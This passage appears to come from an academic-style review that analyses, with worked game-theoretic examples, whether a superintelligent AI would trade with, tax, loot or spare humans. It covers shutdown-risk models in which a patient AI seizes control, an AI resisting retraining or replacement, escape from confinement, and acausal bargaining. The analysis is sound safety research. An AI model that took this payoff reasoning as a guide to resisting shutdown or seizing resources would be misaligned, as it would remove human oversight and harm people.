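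A small theft may not be worth punishing either, and Thompson accepts that humanity might tolerate some small thefts, as societies tolerate some crime. But an AI that understood this could steal a little at a time, keeping each theft too small to be worth punishing.

Next, Thompson supposes that the AI is too strong for any government to punish, but that equally strong AIs rule nearby. Humans can now move some of their zinc production to a rival's territory. If the local AI steals everything, it gets a large amount S once and a smaller amount s in every later period, because people have left. If it only skims, it gets a moderate amount T in every period and people stay. With a discount factor δ, skimming is at least as good as stealing if

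T/(1 − δ) ≥ S + δs/(1 − δ), or δ ≥ (S − T)/(S − s).

A patient AI therefore takes only a little from humans at a time. Thompson calls the result a "market for theft", in which the AIs attract humans by robbing them less. This requires a rival that takes less, and Thompson assumes that one exists, perhaps because it has little use for resources such as zinc. It also requires the local AI to let people leave, though an AI that can ignore every human government could presumably close a border.

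### A ruler that taxes

If the AIs collude, or if one is far stronger than the rest, humans may have nowhere to flee. Thompson expects that even then an AI would tax its subjects instead of looting them, provided that it is patient enough. He borrows the reasoning from the economist Mancur Olson's work on autocrats. A ruler with a secure hold on a population has an "encompassing interest" in what those people produce, and people who lose everything have little reason to keep producing. The AI might even bind itself to a fixed tax rate so that people dare to invest more.

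The condition on δ is the same as before, except that T now stands for tax revenue. Suppose, using invented numbers, that seizing everything humans have yields 100 once and nothing afterwards, while taxing them yields 25 per period forever. Taxing is worth 25/(1 − δ), which is more than 100 only if δ is above 0.75.

However, after the seizure the AI could also use the humans' land and energy without the humans. If that brought in 10 a period, the threshold would rise to (100 − 25)/(100 − 10), or about 0.83. At 20 a period, it would be about 0.94. At 25 or more, seizing is always better than taxing, because the AI gets the 100 and then at least as much in every later period as taxes would have brought.

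Thompson's ranking of the payoffs always puts T above s, so it excludes this case. That ranking is reasonable for a ruler who needs subjects to dig the zinc, but a superintelligence with good enough robots does not need humans. If s is larger than T, patience no longer protects humans, because a patient AI gives more weight to the later periods in which it does better without them.

Thompson argues that a superintelligence would probably be patient, since it can back itself up and has no natural lifespan. Some safety researchers propose giving AIs short-term preferences so that they are less likely to seek power or resist shutdown. Thompson warns against this because a powerful AI that doesn't care about the future would loot rather than trade.

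Patience looks more dangerous if humans can still switch the AI off. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) models an AI that receives a reward of 1 at every step but faces a 1 percent chance of permanent shutdown each time. For a patient AI with a discount factor of 0.99, staying peaceful is worth 1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.99), or about 50. If it seizes control, it gives up the current step's reward and then receives 1 per step with no risk of shutdown, which is worth 0.99/(1 − 0.99) = 99. It will therefore seize control if the fight reduces this value by less than about 49. For a less patient AI with a discount factor of 0.9, staying peaceful is worth about 9.2 and seizing control only 9, so it stays peaceful even if the fight itself would take away no further reward.

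Saklakov assumes that a takeover always succeeds, which makes fighting look better than it is. But even if a failed attempt meant immediate shutdown, the patient AI would still try whenever its chance of success was above about 51 percent and the attempt had no other downside. Patience would make an AI gentler if its hold on power were secure, but more eager to seize power if it were not. The researchers Thompson criticises worry mainly about an AI that humans can still switch off.

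### Payment in advance

Thompson's bleakest case is an AI that gets only one chance to take anything from humans, perhaps because many AIs have weak claims to the same zinc. Such an AI has no reason to tax them. The model comes from the economist Peter Leeson's work on people who traded with bandits in precolonial west central Africa.

If humans pile up zinc for sale, the AI will steal it, so they produce only what they need for themselves and the AI finds almost nothing to take. It can either ignore them or pay today for zinc that they will produce later. Once paid, they deliver, because otherwise the AI would seize what little they own. Suppose the delivered zinc is worth 80 to the AI, and ignoring the humans and doing something else is worth 60. Paying in advance is worthwhile if the AI values a payoff at delivery at least 60/80 = 0.75 times as much as the same payoff today.

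The humans' threat to produce nothing extra is credible because nobody wants to mine zinc that will be stolen, and it works even without an agreement among them. But the model assumes that the AI has no use for the land people live on and cannot force them to work. If the AI could earn 80 or more elsewhere, it would not pay them, and they would be left at subsistence.

Thompson discusses forced labour separately. A patient AI that enslaved people would feed them, educate them and give them medical care to the extent that this raised their output, and would avoid cruelty that lowered it.

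He concludes that the worst outcome, unrestrained looting, requires three conditions together: humans cannot impose credible sanctions, they have no rival AI to flee to, and the AI is short-sighted. But the inference to catastrophe also covers disempowerment, and people whom an AI taxes or enslaves forever have clearly lost control of their future. His argument is therefore much better evidence against extinction than against disempowerment.

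The list also omits a condition that the taxing case depends on, which is that the AI gains more from human production than it would from using the same resources itself. Thompson comes close to this at the end of the paper, when he considers a self-sufficient AI. He thinks it would have little reason to steal but might do great harm as a side effect, for example through pollution, and that humans could bribe it to stop. But if the AI needs nothing that humans make, it is hard to see what they could bribe it with.

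### Contracts and property for AIs

Thompson's AIs mostly prefer theft to trade once nobody can punish them. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) consider an earlier period, when AIs have some chance of escaping human control but would risk a great deal in a fight. They call these AIs "moderate-power" systems and argue that the law could give both humans and AIs a reason to avoid fighting.

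Under current law, an AI is its developer's property. If its goals overlap with the company's by 40 percent, the company will want to replace it with one whose goals overlap by 80 percent. The AI can foresee this, so it has reason to resist. Governments would take the company's side. Salib and Goldstein model this conflict as a prisoner's dilemma between humans and AIs.

| | AIs attack | AIs leave humans alone |
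|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **Humans leave AIs alone** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

An attack here means an attempt to disable the other side permanently. For humans this includes shutting the AI down or retraining it.

They reject several obvious remedies. Threatening the AI with legal penalties achieves little if it already expects to be shut down. If humans promise never to shut it down, they will have more reason to break that promise as the computers become more valuable, so the AI will doubt that they will keep it. A contract in which both sides renounce war is also useless, because no court would be left to enforce it after a successful attack.

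"AI Rights for Human Safety" proposes letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies can. An AI might then invent a vaccine in exchange for computing time to spend on its own goals. A court can enforce a bargain of that size. In the paper's model, each deal gives each side a payoff of 3, and the two sides can keep trading as long as neither attacks. After 1,667 deals, each side has earned 5,001, which is more than the 5,000 it could have gained from a successful surprise attack.

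This calculation leaves out discounting. With a discount factor of δ per deal, an endless series of deals is worth 3/(1 − δ), which exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. No number of deals is enough for a less patient AI, although Salib and Goldstein say that discounting would generally just increase the number required. The 0.9994 threshold may still be modest in practice. If the parties make one deal a day, it means valuing a payoff a year from now at about 80 percent of the same payoff today.

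They also cite evidence that trade makes people more peaceful. In one randomised trial, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. However, the people in such studies had roughly similar abilities, and neither side could expect to stop needing the other soon.

An AI could spend its earnings on becoming strong enough to win a war with little loss. Salib and Goldstein would therefore deny AIs rights to privacy, unsupervised copying and self-improvement, and forbid them to buy weapons or political influence. Humans could also prepare a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips after an AI takeover. Losing that production might do little harm to people, who can manage with simpler chips, but a great deal to an AI. Salib and Goldstein concede that none of this would help against an AI that could win with almost no loss and needed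 nothing from humans.

### Why the two sides might fight anyway

War destroys things that both sides want, so some peaceful division should suit both better than fighting. Salib and Goldstein give an example in which a war would destroy 20 percent of all resources and each side would have an even chance of winning the rest. Each side expects 40 percent from war, so both prefer any division that gives each of them more than 40 percent.

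The bargaining theory of war explains why opponents sometimes fight anyway. Goldstein applies it to AI in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* and argues that two standard causes of war, information failures and commitment problems, are especially likely between AIs and humans.

In the same example, private information can also prevent a deal. Suppose the AI knows that it has an 80 percent chance of winning, while humans believe the odds are even. The AI expects 0.8 × 80 = 64 from war and humans expect 40. These add up to 104, but there is only 100 to divide, so no division satisfies both. As in the castle example, the AI telling humans its true odds would not help if it can lie. Goldstein points out that AI systems' abilities are hard to measure and their inner workings are hard to interpret, so humans would have little means of checking.

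Even when both sides know the odds, they may fight because the AI can't commit to a lasting deal. Suppose each side has an even chance of winning a war today, but everyone expects the AI's chance to rise to 95 percent next year. War next year would then be worth 0.95 × 80 = 76 to the AI, so it would leave humans at most 24. War today is worth 40 to humans. The AI might sincerely offer them 45 forever, but it would have no reason to keep that promise next year, so humans do better to attack now. Salib and Goldstein call this a Thucydides trap, after the historian who blamed the Peloponnesian War on Sparta's fear of a rising Athens. They believe that gains from trade can overcome it, but that seems doubtful if the AI's power grows faster than those gains accumulate.

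Trade also doesn't make peace the only equilibrium. Salib and Goldstein note that their final game is an assurance game, in which each side wants to cooperate if the other does and to attack if the other does. Suppose lasting trade is worth V to each side. An attack yields 5,000 against a peaceful opponent and 1,000 against an attacker, and a peaceful side that suffers an attack gets nothing. If q is the probability that the other side will be peaceful, cooperation is better when

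qV > 5,000q + 1,000(1 − q), or q > 1,000/(V − 4,000).

If V is 10,000, a 17 percent chance of peace is enough. At 6,000 the chance must be above 50 percent, and at 5,100 above 91 percent. Trade that is only slightly more valuable than conquest therefore does little to keep the peace when each side fears the other will attack. Salib and Goldstein suggest granting AIs rights early, while humans still give something up by doing so and AIs are too weak to demand them, to signal that humans mean to cooperate.

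The philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig has proposed a more drastic signal, which is for humanity to surrender first. In *War or Peace Between Humanity and Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he complained that writers on AI risk had neglected an AI that attacks humans because it sees them as a threat to its existence. According to *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (Mossakowski and Grass, 2026), his later work also uses an assurance game, and argues that surrendering first is humanity's best move as long as the AI is likely enough to have cooperative motives.

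With the payoffs above and V at 6,000, surrender would be better than mutual attack if that likelihood exceeded one in six. After a surrender, a cooperative AI would have nothing to fear from humans and no reason to strike. But humans would be defenceless against an AI that would gain more from conquest than from trade, and surrender would not make trade more valuable.

Mossakowski and Grass find the proposal far too pessimistic and the game too simple, since each side moves only once and can only attack or surrender. They want humans to give AIs more autonomy step by step and to negotiate with them about their goals. They suggest the Berge equilibrium as a model, in which each player chooses what is best for the other, so both cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. They admit that this requires each side to understand the other's goals, believe that the other is trying to serve them, and be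 able to detect betrayal, and that current AI development meets none of these requirements. More importantly, a paperclip maximiser would choose what is best for humans only if that also led to more paperclips.

They also suggest shared signals that let both sides coordinate, such as a publicly negotiated constitution. These signals could help in an assurance game, where each side wants to do what the other does, but not if the AI preferred conquest whatever humans did. Saklakov argues that if the AI loses nothing by fighting, no stable peace exists, because rational humans will foresee the danger and try to shut the AI down first.

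### What humans could sell

Whether the AI prefers peace thus depends largely on what humans can offer it. Salib and Goldstein expect AI to eventually surpass people at every economically valuable task, but they don't think this would end trade. Their reason is comparative advantage, the principle that a less able worker is still worth hiring if the abler one has something better to do.

They give the example of Alice, a tax lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. Betty, an accountant, needs a full hour and charges $300. Alice hires Betty, since doing the return herself would cost her $500 in lost fees. Similarly, an AI that wanted to find as many prime numbers as possible might pay humans to maintain its servers. The better it became at finding primes, the more primes it would give up by doing the maintenance itself. The economics writer Noah Smith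 has made a similar argument that humans could have well-paid jobs in a world of superior AI.

Yudkowsky has objected that comparative advantage does not guarantee a living wage. Suppose an AI's robot can either maintain ten servers or make 100 paperclips in an hour, and a human can maintain one server in an hour. The AI gives up 10 paperclips for each server the robot maintains, so it gains by hiring a human for anything less than that. But suppose the AI could make 15 paperclips with the land and energy needed to keep the human alive for that hour. The human could not live on a wage of less than 10 paperclips, and the AI would do better to take the land.

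Technical progress does not clearly help the worker. If the robot improves enough to make 200 paperclips an hour, the AI will pay the worker up to 20, but the land may then yield 30. If the robot instead becomes able to maintain twenty servers an hour, the highest wage falls to 5. In economic models of full automation, wages fall to the cost of the computing that would replace the worker.

Salib and Goldstein accept part of this objection. If energy limits what an AI can do, it will want all of it and let humans "starve in the dark". They are more hopeful if the limit is computer chips, which people don't need to survive. A very capable AI might also build fusion reactors, which would end the scarcity of energy. But making chips takes energy, and Smith concedes that if AIs can turn energy into more computing, they could gain by starving humans to build more AI. The argument therefore requires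 chips to stay scarce even if AIs get more energy and land.

Other critics doubt that much trade would take place. Voluntary exchange has been very good for humans, but it has done little for orangutans, which have almost no part in the human economy even though they can do some things better than people. Defenders of trade can answer that humans, unlike orangutans, can make and enforce contracts. But an AI would also have to want something that humans sell, and it may not. In chess, for example, the best players are now computers, and a human partner adds nothing to their play.

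People also make systematic mistakes about what is good for them, so a superintelligence could offer bargains that they accept freely and later regret. Screening out such offers would require knowing what is good for humans and building that knowledge into the rules, which is much of the alignment problem that trade was supposed to avoid.

### When the AI can manage alone

Even when both sides gain from a deal, most of what they produce together can go to the side that needs the deal less. Suppose humans and an AI can produce 100 together and agree to split the surplus equally, where the surplus is whatever they produce beyond what they could get separately. If neither could get anything alone, each gets 50. If the AI could get 90 alone and humans nothing, the surplus is only 10, so humans get 5 and the AI gets 95.

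Those 5 may be less than humans had before the AI existed. They might have lived on 40 then, but if they refuse the deal now, the AI takes their land and they get nothing. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) builds a general argument on the difference between what humans had without the AI and what they would get by refusing its deal. Bargaining guarantees each side only what it would get if the talks failed, so an agreement can be peaceful and acceptable to everyone and still leave humans worse off than if they had never met the AI.

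Mohseni models how a fixed stock of resources is divided between humans and an AI that gives human welfare no weight. Suppose the AI's technology makes resources in human hands five times as productive, so humans need only a fifth of the stock to live as well as before. Suppose also that this fifth is enough to sustain the labour and institutions the AI uses. If the AI leaves humans that fifth, it has four fifths of the resources and works at full productivity. If it takes everything, it loses human help and works less productively. A deal can benefit both sides only if the AI working alone would be less than 80 percent as productive as it is with humans.

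This condition doesn't depend on the AI's overall capability, which multiplies the AI's output equally with and without a deal. A very powerful AI that depends on human labour can therefore be a better trading partner than a much weaker one that doesn't. Dependence usually falls as capability rises, but Mohseni treats this as an assumption, which would fail if new tasks for humans kept appearing.

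Humans can also gain leverage from what they could destroy. In the same example, if the AI no longer needed humans at all, they could keep their old standard of living only if they could destroy more than a fifth of what the AI could produce. Salib and Goldstein's plan to cripple chip production might give them that power at first. But if the AI's output grew a hundredfold and the possible damage stayed the same, the damage would fall from a fifth of its output to a five-hundredth.

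Once humans lose both kinds of leverage, they stay as well off as before only if the AI cares about them to some degree. Mohseni concludes that trade is no substitute for alignment. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* also warns against relying on dependence or control to keep AIs aligned indefinitely.

Mohseni acknowledges a counterargument from the AI researcher Matthew Barnett, who has argued that an AI that no longer needs humans also has less reason to harm them. This is plausible if the AI has plenty of resources elsewhere and would lose a lot in a fight. But an AI that has no use for people can still want the land they live on. A pure paperclip maximiser would take that land for even a small net gain in paperclips.

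An AI might also have a reason for restraint that doesn't depend on humans. Thompson mentions an argument by the economist Joshua Gans (2018) that a paperclip maximiser may hold back from seizing everything because it would have to delegate the work to other AIs and might be unable to control them. An assistant assigned to gather resources could keep them for its own purposes, so the maximiser would face the same problem with its assistant as humans face with the maximiser.

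Thompson sets this possibility aside by assuming that his superintelligence is strong enough to control its sub-agents. Gans's argument is most convincing for an AI that can foresee the problem but can't solve it. An AI that learned to build assistants with exactly the goals it wanted would no longer have this reason to hold back.

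## Arguments from agents the AI cannot observe

An AI that needs nothing from humans may still have to take other powerful agents into account. Another civilisation's AI may be expanding towards it and may meet it in a million years. Agents too far away ever to meet it may reason much as it does. Someone may be simulating its whole world to see how it behaves. Each possibility could give a paperclip maximiser a reason to follow cooperative norms, even towards people who have no power over it.

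### Correlated choices

The argument about distant agents relies on the idea that similar agents tend to make the same choices. Suppose the paperclip AI from the steel game plays the prisoner's dilemma only once, against an AI with a different goal but a similar way of making decisions, and their choices match with probability q. If the paperclip AI cooperates, it gets 3 when the choices match and 0 when they don't. If it defects, it gets 1 when they match and 5 when they don't. Given its own choice, cooperating therefore has the higher expected payoff if

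3q > q + 5(1 − q), or q > 5/7.

At q = 0.9, for example, cooperating is worth 2.7 and defecting 1.4. The two AIs can't communicate or punish each other. Neither AI's choice causes the other's, but each is evidence of what the other AI will do. *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) calls this kind of cooperation superrationality, a term taken from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter.

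Decision theorists disagree about whether such evidence should count. *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (Isaacs and Levinstein, 2024) explains that evidential decision theory recommends the act that gives the best distribution over outcomes. Causal decision theory recommends the act that gives the best distribution when whatever the agent can't control is held fixed, including the other player's choice. If the other AI cooperates with probability c, defecting yields 5c + (1 − c) and cooperating yields 3c. Defecting is better by 1 + c, whatever c is, so a causal decision theorist defects even against an exact copy of itself. Functional decision theory, which would let Häggström's kidnapped AI refuse its ultimatum, generally agrees with evidential decision theory here.

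The standard test case is Newcomb's problem. A reliable predictor has put $1,000 in one box, and $1 million in a second box only if it predicted that the player would take just the second box. In a 2014 survey that Oesterheld cites, about 30 percent of philosophers favoured taking both boxes, as causal decision theory recommends, and about 20 percent favoured taking only the second. *On Functional Decision Theory* defends taking both even when the boxes are transparent, although most people who do so leave with $1,000 and nearly all who take only the second leave with $1 million.

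A causal decision theorist would still cooperate with some copies. If it knows that someone will copy it tonight, it can commit this morning to cooperating, which will cause its copies to cooperate too. But it can't influence agents that already exist elsewhere in this way.

Nobody knows which of these theories a future AI's behaviour would fit. Competition would not necessarily favour AIs that accept correlated choice. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* points out that an agent can maximise expected utility by such a theory's standard without acquiring more resources than its rivals.

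### Cooperation with distant agents

Oesterheld applies superrationality to agents that can never interact because they live in remote parts of the universe or in other universes. Few of them will closely resemble any given AI, but weak correlations add up across many agents. He adapts a game of Hofstadter's in which each of 20 players can either give every other player $2 or take $5. Suppose that a player's cooperation raises the probability that each of the other 19 cooperates by d. The player's expected gain from cooperating is 19 × $2 × d = $38d, which exceeds the forgone $5 if d is above about 13 percent. With 20,000 other players, d only has to exceed 5/40,000, or one in 8,000.

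In the cosmic version, agents promote each other's values wherever this takes little away from their own. Oesterheld imagines an agent that only wants to reduce suffering and lives where little suffering remains. It can gain one unit of utility for itself, or create a flourishing society that is worth 100 units to distant agents with other values. If it creates the society, similar agents elsewhere are more likely to reduce suffering. Oesterheld concludes that all such agents should maximise the same weighted sum of their utility functions. A paperclip maximiser that agreed would use some of its resources for art, happiness or whatever its distant partners valued.

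AIs with very different goals would then behave alike, but only because each expected to serve its original goal better that way. Oesterheld compares this to an egoist in sixteenth-century Spain who lives as a devout Catholic to avoid punishment. He endorses the orthogonality thesis and remarks that pure sadists could use superrationality to get more hours of torture. He also thinks engineers would still have to worry about an AI's goals. If m equally powerful AIs join the compromise, each AI's original goal gets a weight of 1/m in the actions of all m AIs, so it matters as much overall as it would have without the compromise.

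One of his examples resembles the relation between a superintelligence and humanity. The leader of a civilisation discovers a much more primitive one, and her advisers recommend destroying it for its resources. She doesn't know whether stronger civilisations exist that might one day face the same decision about hers. Sparing the weaker civilisation would be evidence that a stronger one would spare hers, so she has a reason to be merciful even though the weaker civilisation can never do anything for her in return.

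But humans might not benefit from this reasoning. Oesterheld argues that superrational agents can safely exclude anyone who does not cooperate on superrational grounds, because they know the exclusion will never apply to them. Most people probably don't reason superrationally. When Hofstadter tried a version of his game on 20 friends and colleagues, 14 defected, and one of the six cooperators said he did so because he didn't want to go on record in an international journal as a defector.

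The argument also weakens once an agent has good evidence of what the others will do, because its own choice then gives it little further evidence about them. A leader who learned that her civilisation was the strongest would similarly have nothing to fear. Oesterheld's remedy is to be "updateless", which means following the policy one would have chosen before learning such facts. A superintelligence that knew it was stronger than humanity would also have to reason this way for the argument to apply to it.

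### Shared norms and the cosmic host

The AI researcher Andrew Critch thinks agents without causal contact would rely more on shared norms than on trades between pairs. In *Acausal normalcy*, he argues that they could arrive at such norms by reasoning about each other, without running simulations that take a lot of computation.

Critch uses a result called Payor's lemma to show that this doesn't require an endless regress in which each agent thinks about what the others think about it. Let x be the statement that all the agents support some norm. Suppose they can verify that they will all support it once they can prove the conditional "if x is provable, then x is true". If x is provable, then so is the conditional, because x is its second half. The agents will then support the norm, so x is true. This reasoning proves the conditional, so the agents support the norm.

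Critch expects the norms to include respect for boundaries, such as a person's skin, a garden fence or a national border, which nobody should cross without the consent of those on the other side. An AI that applied this norm to humans would leave their bodies and homes alone. But Critch strongly suspects that AIs would not automatically discover and obey such norms, and he does not present them as a solution to AI safety. He also sidesteps the question of whether agents would value the norms for their own sake or as a means. Wei Dai, a longtime writer on decision theory, suggested in the comments that most of the agents might be unaligned AIs that other civilisations had created by accident. Such AIs might agree to respect each other's boundaries but ignore those of their creators.

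*AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (Bostrom, 2024) uses "cosmic host" for the agents whose preferences dominate at the largest scale. They could be alien superintelligences, the simulators of our world or a god. Bostrom thinks a host probably exists because there are several ways one could exist. For example, an infinite universe would contain infinitely many advanced civilisations. The host could influence regions beyond its reach by predicting how agents there would act and adjusting its own actions in places those agents care about.

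A superintelligence would be better than humans at working out what the host wants. Bostrom expects it to comply if it has prudential reasons to, but purely moral reasons would motivate only an AI that already had moral motives. The prudential argument is therefore about the AI's behaviour, not its final goals. He also raises the possibility that advanced agents' values might converge, or that almost all alignment failures might lead to the same wrong goal. Either would count against the predictive version of the orthogonality thesis.

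The host would not necessarily want humans to succeed at alignment. Bostrom thinks it would probably care less about what a new AI wants than about whether the AI is cooperative and easy to satisfy. The host may therefore favour an AI with human values, since people would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1 percent chance of 100 galaxies. But if failures of alignment generally produce AIs with the same goal, and the host consists mostly of such AIs, it may prefer that humans fail.

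### What humans have to offer

In *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*, the AI safety researcher Nate Soares accepts that a paperclip maximiser may cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, but argues that it would do so to get more paperclips, not out of fellow feeling for others who reason similarly. It would defect against a rock with the word "cooperate" written on it, because the rock's behaviour does not depend on what the maximiser does.

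Soares thinks humans are too much like the rock. Suppose that people have confined a paperclip maximiser and offer to release it in exchange for half of the reachable universe. They study its code, estimate a 50 percent chance that it will keep the bargain, and release it because an expected quarter of the universe is good enough. They would also have released an AI that looked the same to them but would break the bargain, so the paperclip maximiser gains nothing by keeping it. It has a reason to keep the bargain only if they can tell whether its distant future self would do so. People who understood minds that well could probably build a benevolent AI instead. Soares also expects that in practice the AI would hack its way out.

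He doubts that friendly agents elsewhere would rescue humanity. They would have to compensate the AI for the paperclips it gave up, and could do more good with the same resources in universes without a paperclip maximiser. He also sees no particular reason to think that simulators would reward kindness to humans rather than, say, filling the universe with corkscrews.

Soares concedes that an AI might scan human brains before killing everyone, in case it later met aliens who would pay for the scans in paperclips. Kind aliens might then give the scanned people a place to live. But those people would owe this to the aliens' compassion, and everything else of value on Earth would be gone.

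### Rewards from humans who survive

*You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (Matolcsi, 2024) proposes a bargain in which the simulators have an obvious reason to care about humans, because they are humanity's own descendants. If humanity aligns its AI and settles much of the universe, it could simulate many societies that are about to build a superintelligence. If an unaligned AI takes over a simulated world, the simulators give it ten real planets, provided that it permanently commits itself to leaving humans free on Earth and does so before it is intelligent enough to tell whether its world is real. Otherwise, the best it can expect is a server to run on.

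An AI that had just taken over the real Earth could not rule out that it was in such a simulation. Let s be the probability it assigns to being in one. By sparing humans, it would gain ten planets if it is in a simulation and lose one if it isn't, so it should spare them if 10s > 1 − s, which is true when s is above 1/11, or about 9 percent.

This proposal avoids several of Soares's objections. The simulators ask for one planet rather than half the universe, and the AI can learn what they want by reading what people have written. The proposal also relies on a reward rather than a threat. Soares argues that a sophisticated AI would ignore threats, since giving in to them would invite more.

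In the comments on the proposal, Lucius Bushnaq objected that the AI could run simulations too. After taking over, it could simulate so many young AIs, all free to pursue their goals, that its younger self would have expected to be one of them. Matolcsi answered that running simulations takes far fewer resources than giving up planets would lose. Humans might give up many planets to save one Earth, but an AI that values all planets equally would not.

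If that is right, the total payment matters more than the number of simulations. Let p be the share of possible histories in which humanity succeeds, and let N be the number of planets its descendants pay out in each of them. An AI that considers all these histories together gains by sparing humans if

pN > 1 − p.

If p is 1 percent, 100 planets are enough. If p is one in a billion, about a billion planets are needed, which a civilisation spread across many galaxies could supply. But Soares replied that p could be far lower. If success depended on 75 fair coins all landing heads, p would be 2⁻⁷⁵ and N would have to be about 4 × 10²². The survivors would then struggle to get back a single star system, even by trading everything they had.

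Soares stresses that p differs from people's confidence that they will succeed. Someone may give humanity a 20 percent chance because she can't tell whether alignment is easy or hard. If it is hard, humanity may fail in nearly every history that continues from today, not just 80 percent of them. Counting histories that diverged long ago, or other species, adds more survivors who could contribute resources but also more failures for them to rescue. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt was more optimistic. He guessed that beings who evolved naturally might control half of all resources, that many of them would contribute, and that a hundred-millionth of the total might be enough to prevent the killing.

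The survivors might also decide not to hand over the promised planets. Wei Dai pointed out that people today cannot bind their descendants, who will be safe and may have better uses for the planets. Matolcsi compared the promise to a child's solemn vow to spend a hundred-millionth of his future wealth on action figures, a vow he might well keep as a rich adult. Wei Dai replied that the adult would hardly miss the money, whereas descendants who wanted to create as much happiness as possible would have a use for every planet.

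### When the argument could protect anyone

The probabilities in all these arguments are guesses. *What can we say about the cosmic host* asks whether Bostrom's idea is mostly unfalsifiable, and finds poor support for its assumptions about what aliens and superintelligences would want. Oesterheld admits that experiments can't settle the dispute about correlated choice either. If someone cooperates with her copy and wins, a causal decision theorist will say that the copy would have cooperated anyway. Researchers now call Oesterheld's idea evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL). The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview* of work on ECL says it is not currently one of the group's research priorities.

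A comment on *ECL potential objections and FAQ* answers the related charge that such reasoning relies on tiny chances of enormous payoffs. When very many similar agents make the same choice, even an action that rarely makes a difference locally is likely to make a large difference overall. This is a good reply if those agents exist, but it gives no evidence that they do or that they care about humans.

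Distant agents or simulators could protect humans only if the AI took them seriously when it was able to kill everyone. The AI would also have to care about something they could give it, which an AI concerned only with events on Earth might not. The agents or simulators would have to want humans alive more than anything else they could get with the same resources, and offer the AI more than it would gain by taking Earth. If the AI's only link to them was a similar way of reasoning, it would also need a decision theory that accounts for correlated choices.

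Matolcsi's proposal comes closest to meeting these conditions, since humanity's descendants would have a special reason to reward the AI and one planet is a tiny part of what an expanding AI could take. But it requires humanity to solve the alignment problem without such help in enough other histories. Even then, humans would keep only Earth and the AI would take the rest of the reachable universe, so the bargain would prevent extinction but not disempowerment.

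## When the pattern of connections favours cooperation

An AI will at least start out with neighbours, such as the companies, people and other AIs it deals with every day, whereas distant civilisations and simulators may not exist. The population models in earlier sections mostly let any agent meet any other. Network models restrict each agent to a few regular partners, and this restriction alone can sustain cooperation among agents that never punish anyone, remember nothing and can't see one another's goals. Because a superintelligence would also be part of a network, some people conclude that it would cooperate with the other members.

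### Why clusters of cooperators survive

A network, or graph, consists of nodes and the links between them. Each node holds one player, who interacts only with its neighbours, the players linked to it. A cooperator loses an amount c for each neighbour, and each neighbour gains a larger benefit b. A defector loses nothing but still gains b from every neighbour who cooperates, so any two neighbours face a prisoner's dilemma. The players have fixed strategies and do not reason about the game. A strategy that earns more tends to spread because others copy it or because its users leave more offspring.

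If everyone meets everyone and a share x of the population cooperates, a defector earns xb per encounter on average and a cooperator earns xb − c, so cooperators always do worse and eventually die out. On a network, however, players copy their neighbours, so cooperators tend to end up next to each other and receive much of the help that cooperators give.

Suppose the players sit in a circle, each with two neighbours, and a block of cooperators borders a block of defectors. At each step, one randomly chosen player drops its strategy and copies a neighbour, more often the one that earns more. Only the two players at the border can change, since all the others have neighbours with the same strategy as their own. If the border defector is chosen, its cooperating neighbour earns b − 2c, with the b coming from the cooperator behind it, and its defecting neighbour earns nothing. If the border cooperator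 is chosen, its cooperating neighbour earns 2b − 2c and its defecting neighbour earns b. In both cases the cooperating neighbour earns b − 2c more than the defecting one, so the cluster of cooperators tends to grow if the benefit is more than twice the cost.

Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues (2006), in *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs*, extended this result to networks in which every player has k neighbours. Selection favours cooperation if

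b/c > k.

To see why, suppose a cooperator and a defector are competing to fill a vacant position next to both of them. Each has k − 1 other neighbours. Because strategies spread locally, the cooperator's other neighbours include, on average, one more cooperator than the defector's do. The cooperator therefore receives b more, but it loses c by helping each of its k neighbours, so its advantage is b − ck.

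With a benefit of 5, a cost of 1 and four neighbours, the advantage is 5 − 4 = 1, so selection favours cooperation, but with six neighbours it is 5 − 6 = −1 and defection is favoured. Fewer neighbours help because each cooperator divides its help among fewer individuals. The rule resembles Hamilton's rule in biology, which says that selection favours helping a relative if b/c exceeds 1/r, where r measures how closely the two are related.

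"Favours" has a modest meaning here. If strategies made no difference, a single cooperator among N − 1 defectors would have a 1/N chance that its strategy eventually took over the whole population. Selection favours cooperation if the chance is higher than that. It is approximately

1/N + w × (b − ck) × (N − 1)/(2N),

where w is the strength of selection, or how much the game affects a player's success in spreading its strategy. In a population of 100 with w = 0.001, the chance is about 1.05 percent with four neighbours and 0.95 percent with six. Even in the favourable case, a lone cooperator nearly always fails.

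### How much depends on the way strategies spread

The derivation assumes that selection is weak and that the population is much larger than the number of neighbours. In simulations by Ohtsuki and colleagues, the rule also worked fairly well on networks where players have different numbers of neighbours, with k as the average. The rule is much more sensitive to how strategies spread.

| How a strategy spreads | When selection favours cooperation | Benefit 5, cost 1, four neighbours |
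|---|---|---|
| Death–birth: a random player dies, and its neighbours compete for the vacant position | b/c > k | Favours cooperation |
| Imitation: a random player keeps its strategy or copies a neighbour, depending on what each earns | b/c > k + 2 | Favours defection |
| Birth–death: a successful player reproduces, and its offspring replaces a random neighbour | Never | Favours defection |

The circle shows why the birth–death case does not favour cooperation. The cooperator and the defector at the border now compete directly for the chance to reproduce. The cooperator earns b − 2c, while the defector earns b from the cooperator's help.

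Hauert, in *Evolutionary Dynamics*, reports simulations with stronger selection. Each player on a square grid had four neighbours and copied only those who earned more, with a higher probability the larger the difference. Cooperators died out unless the benefit was about 14 times the cost. *Topological traps in evolutionary games* (2026) also notes that the level of cooperation depends sensitively on the network and the details of how players update their strategies. A general claim that networks promote cooperation therefore needs to specify how the agents learn or reproduce.

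### Hubs and strong ties

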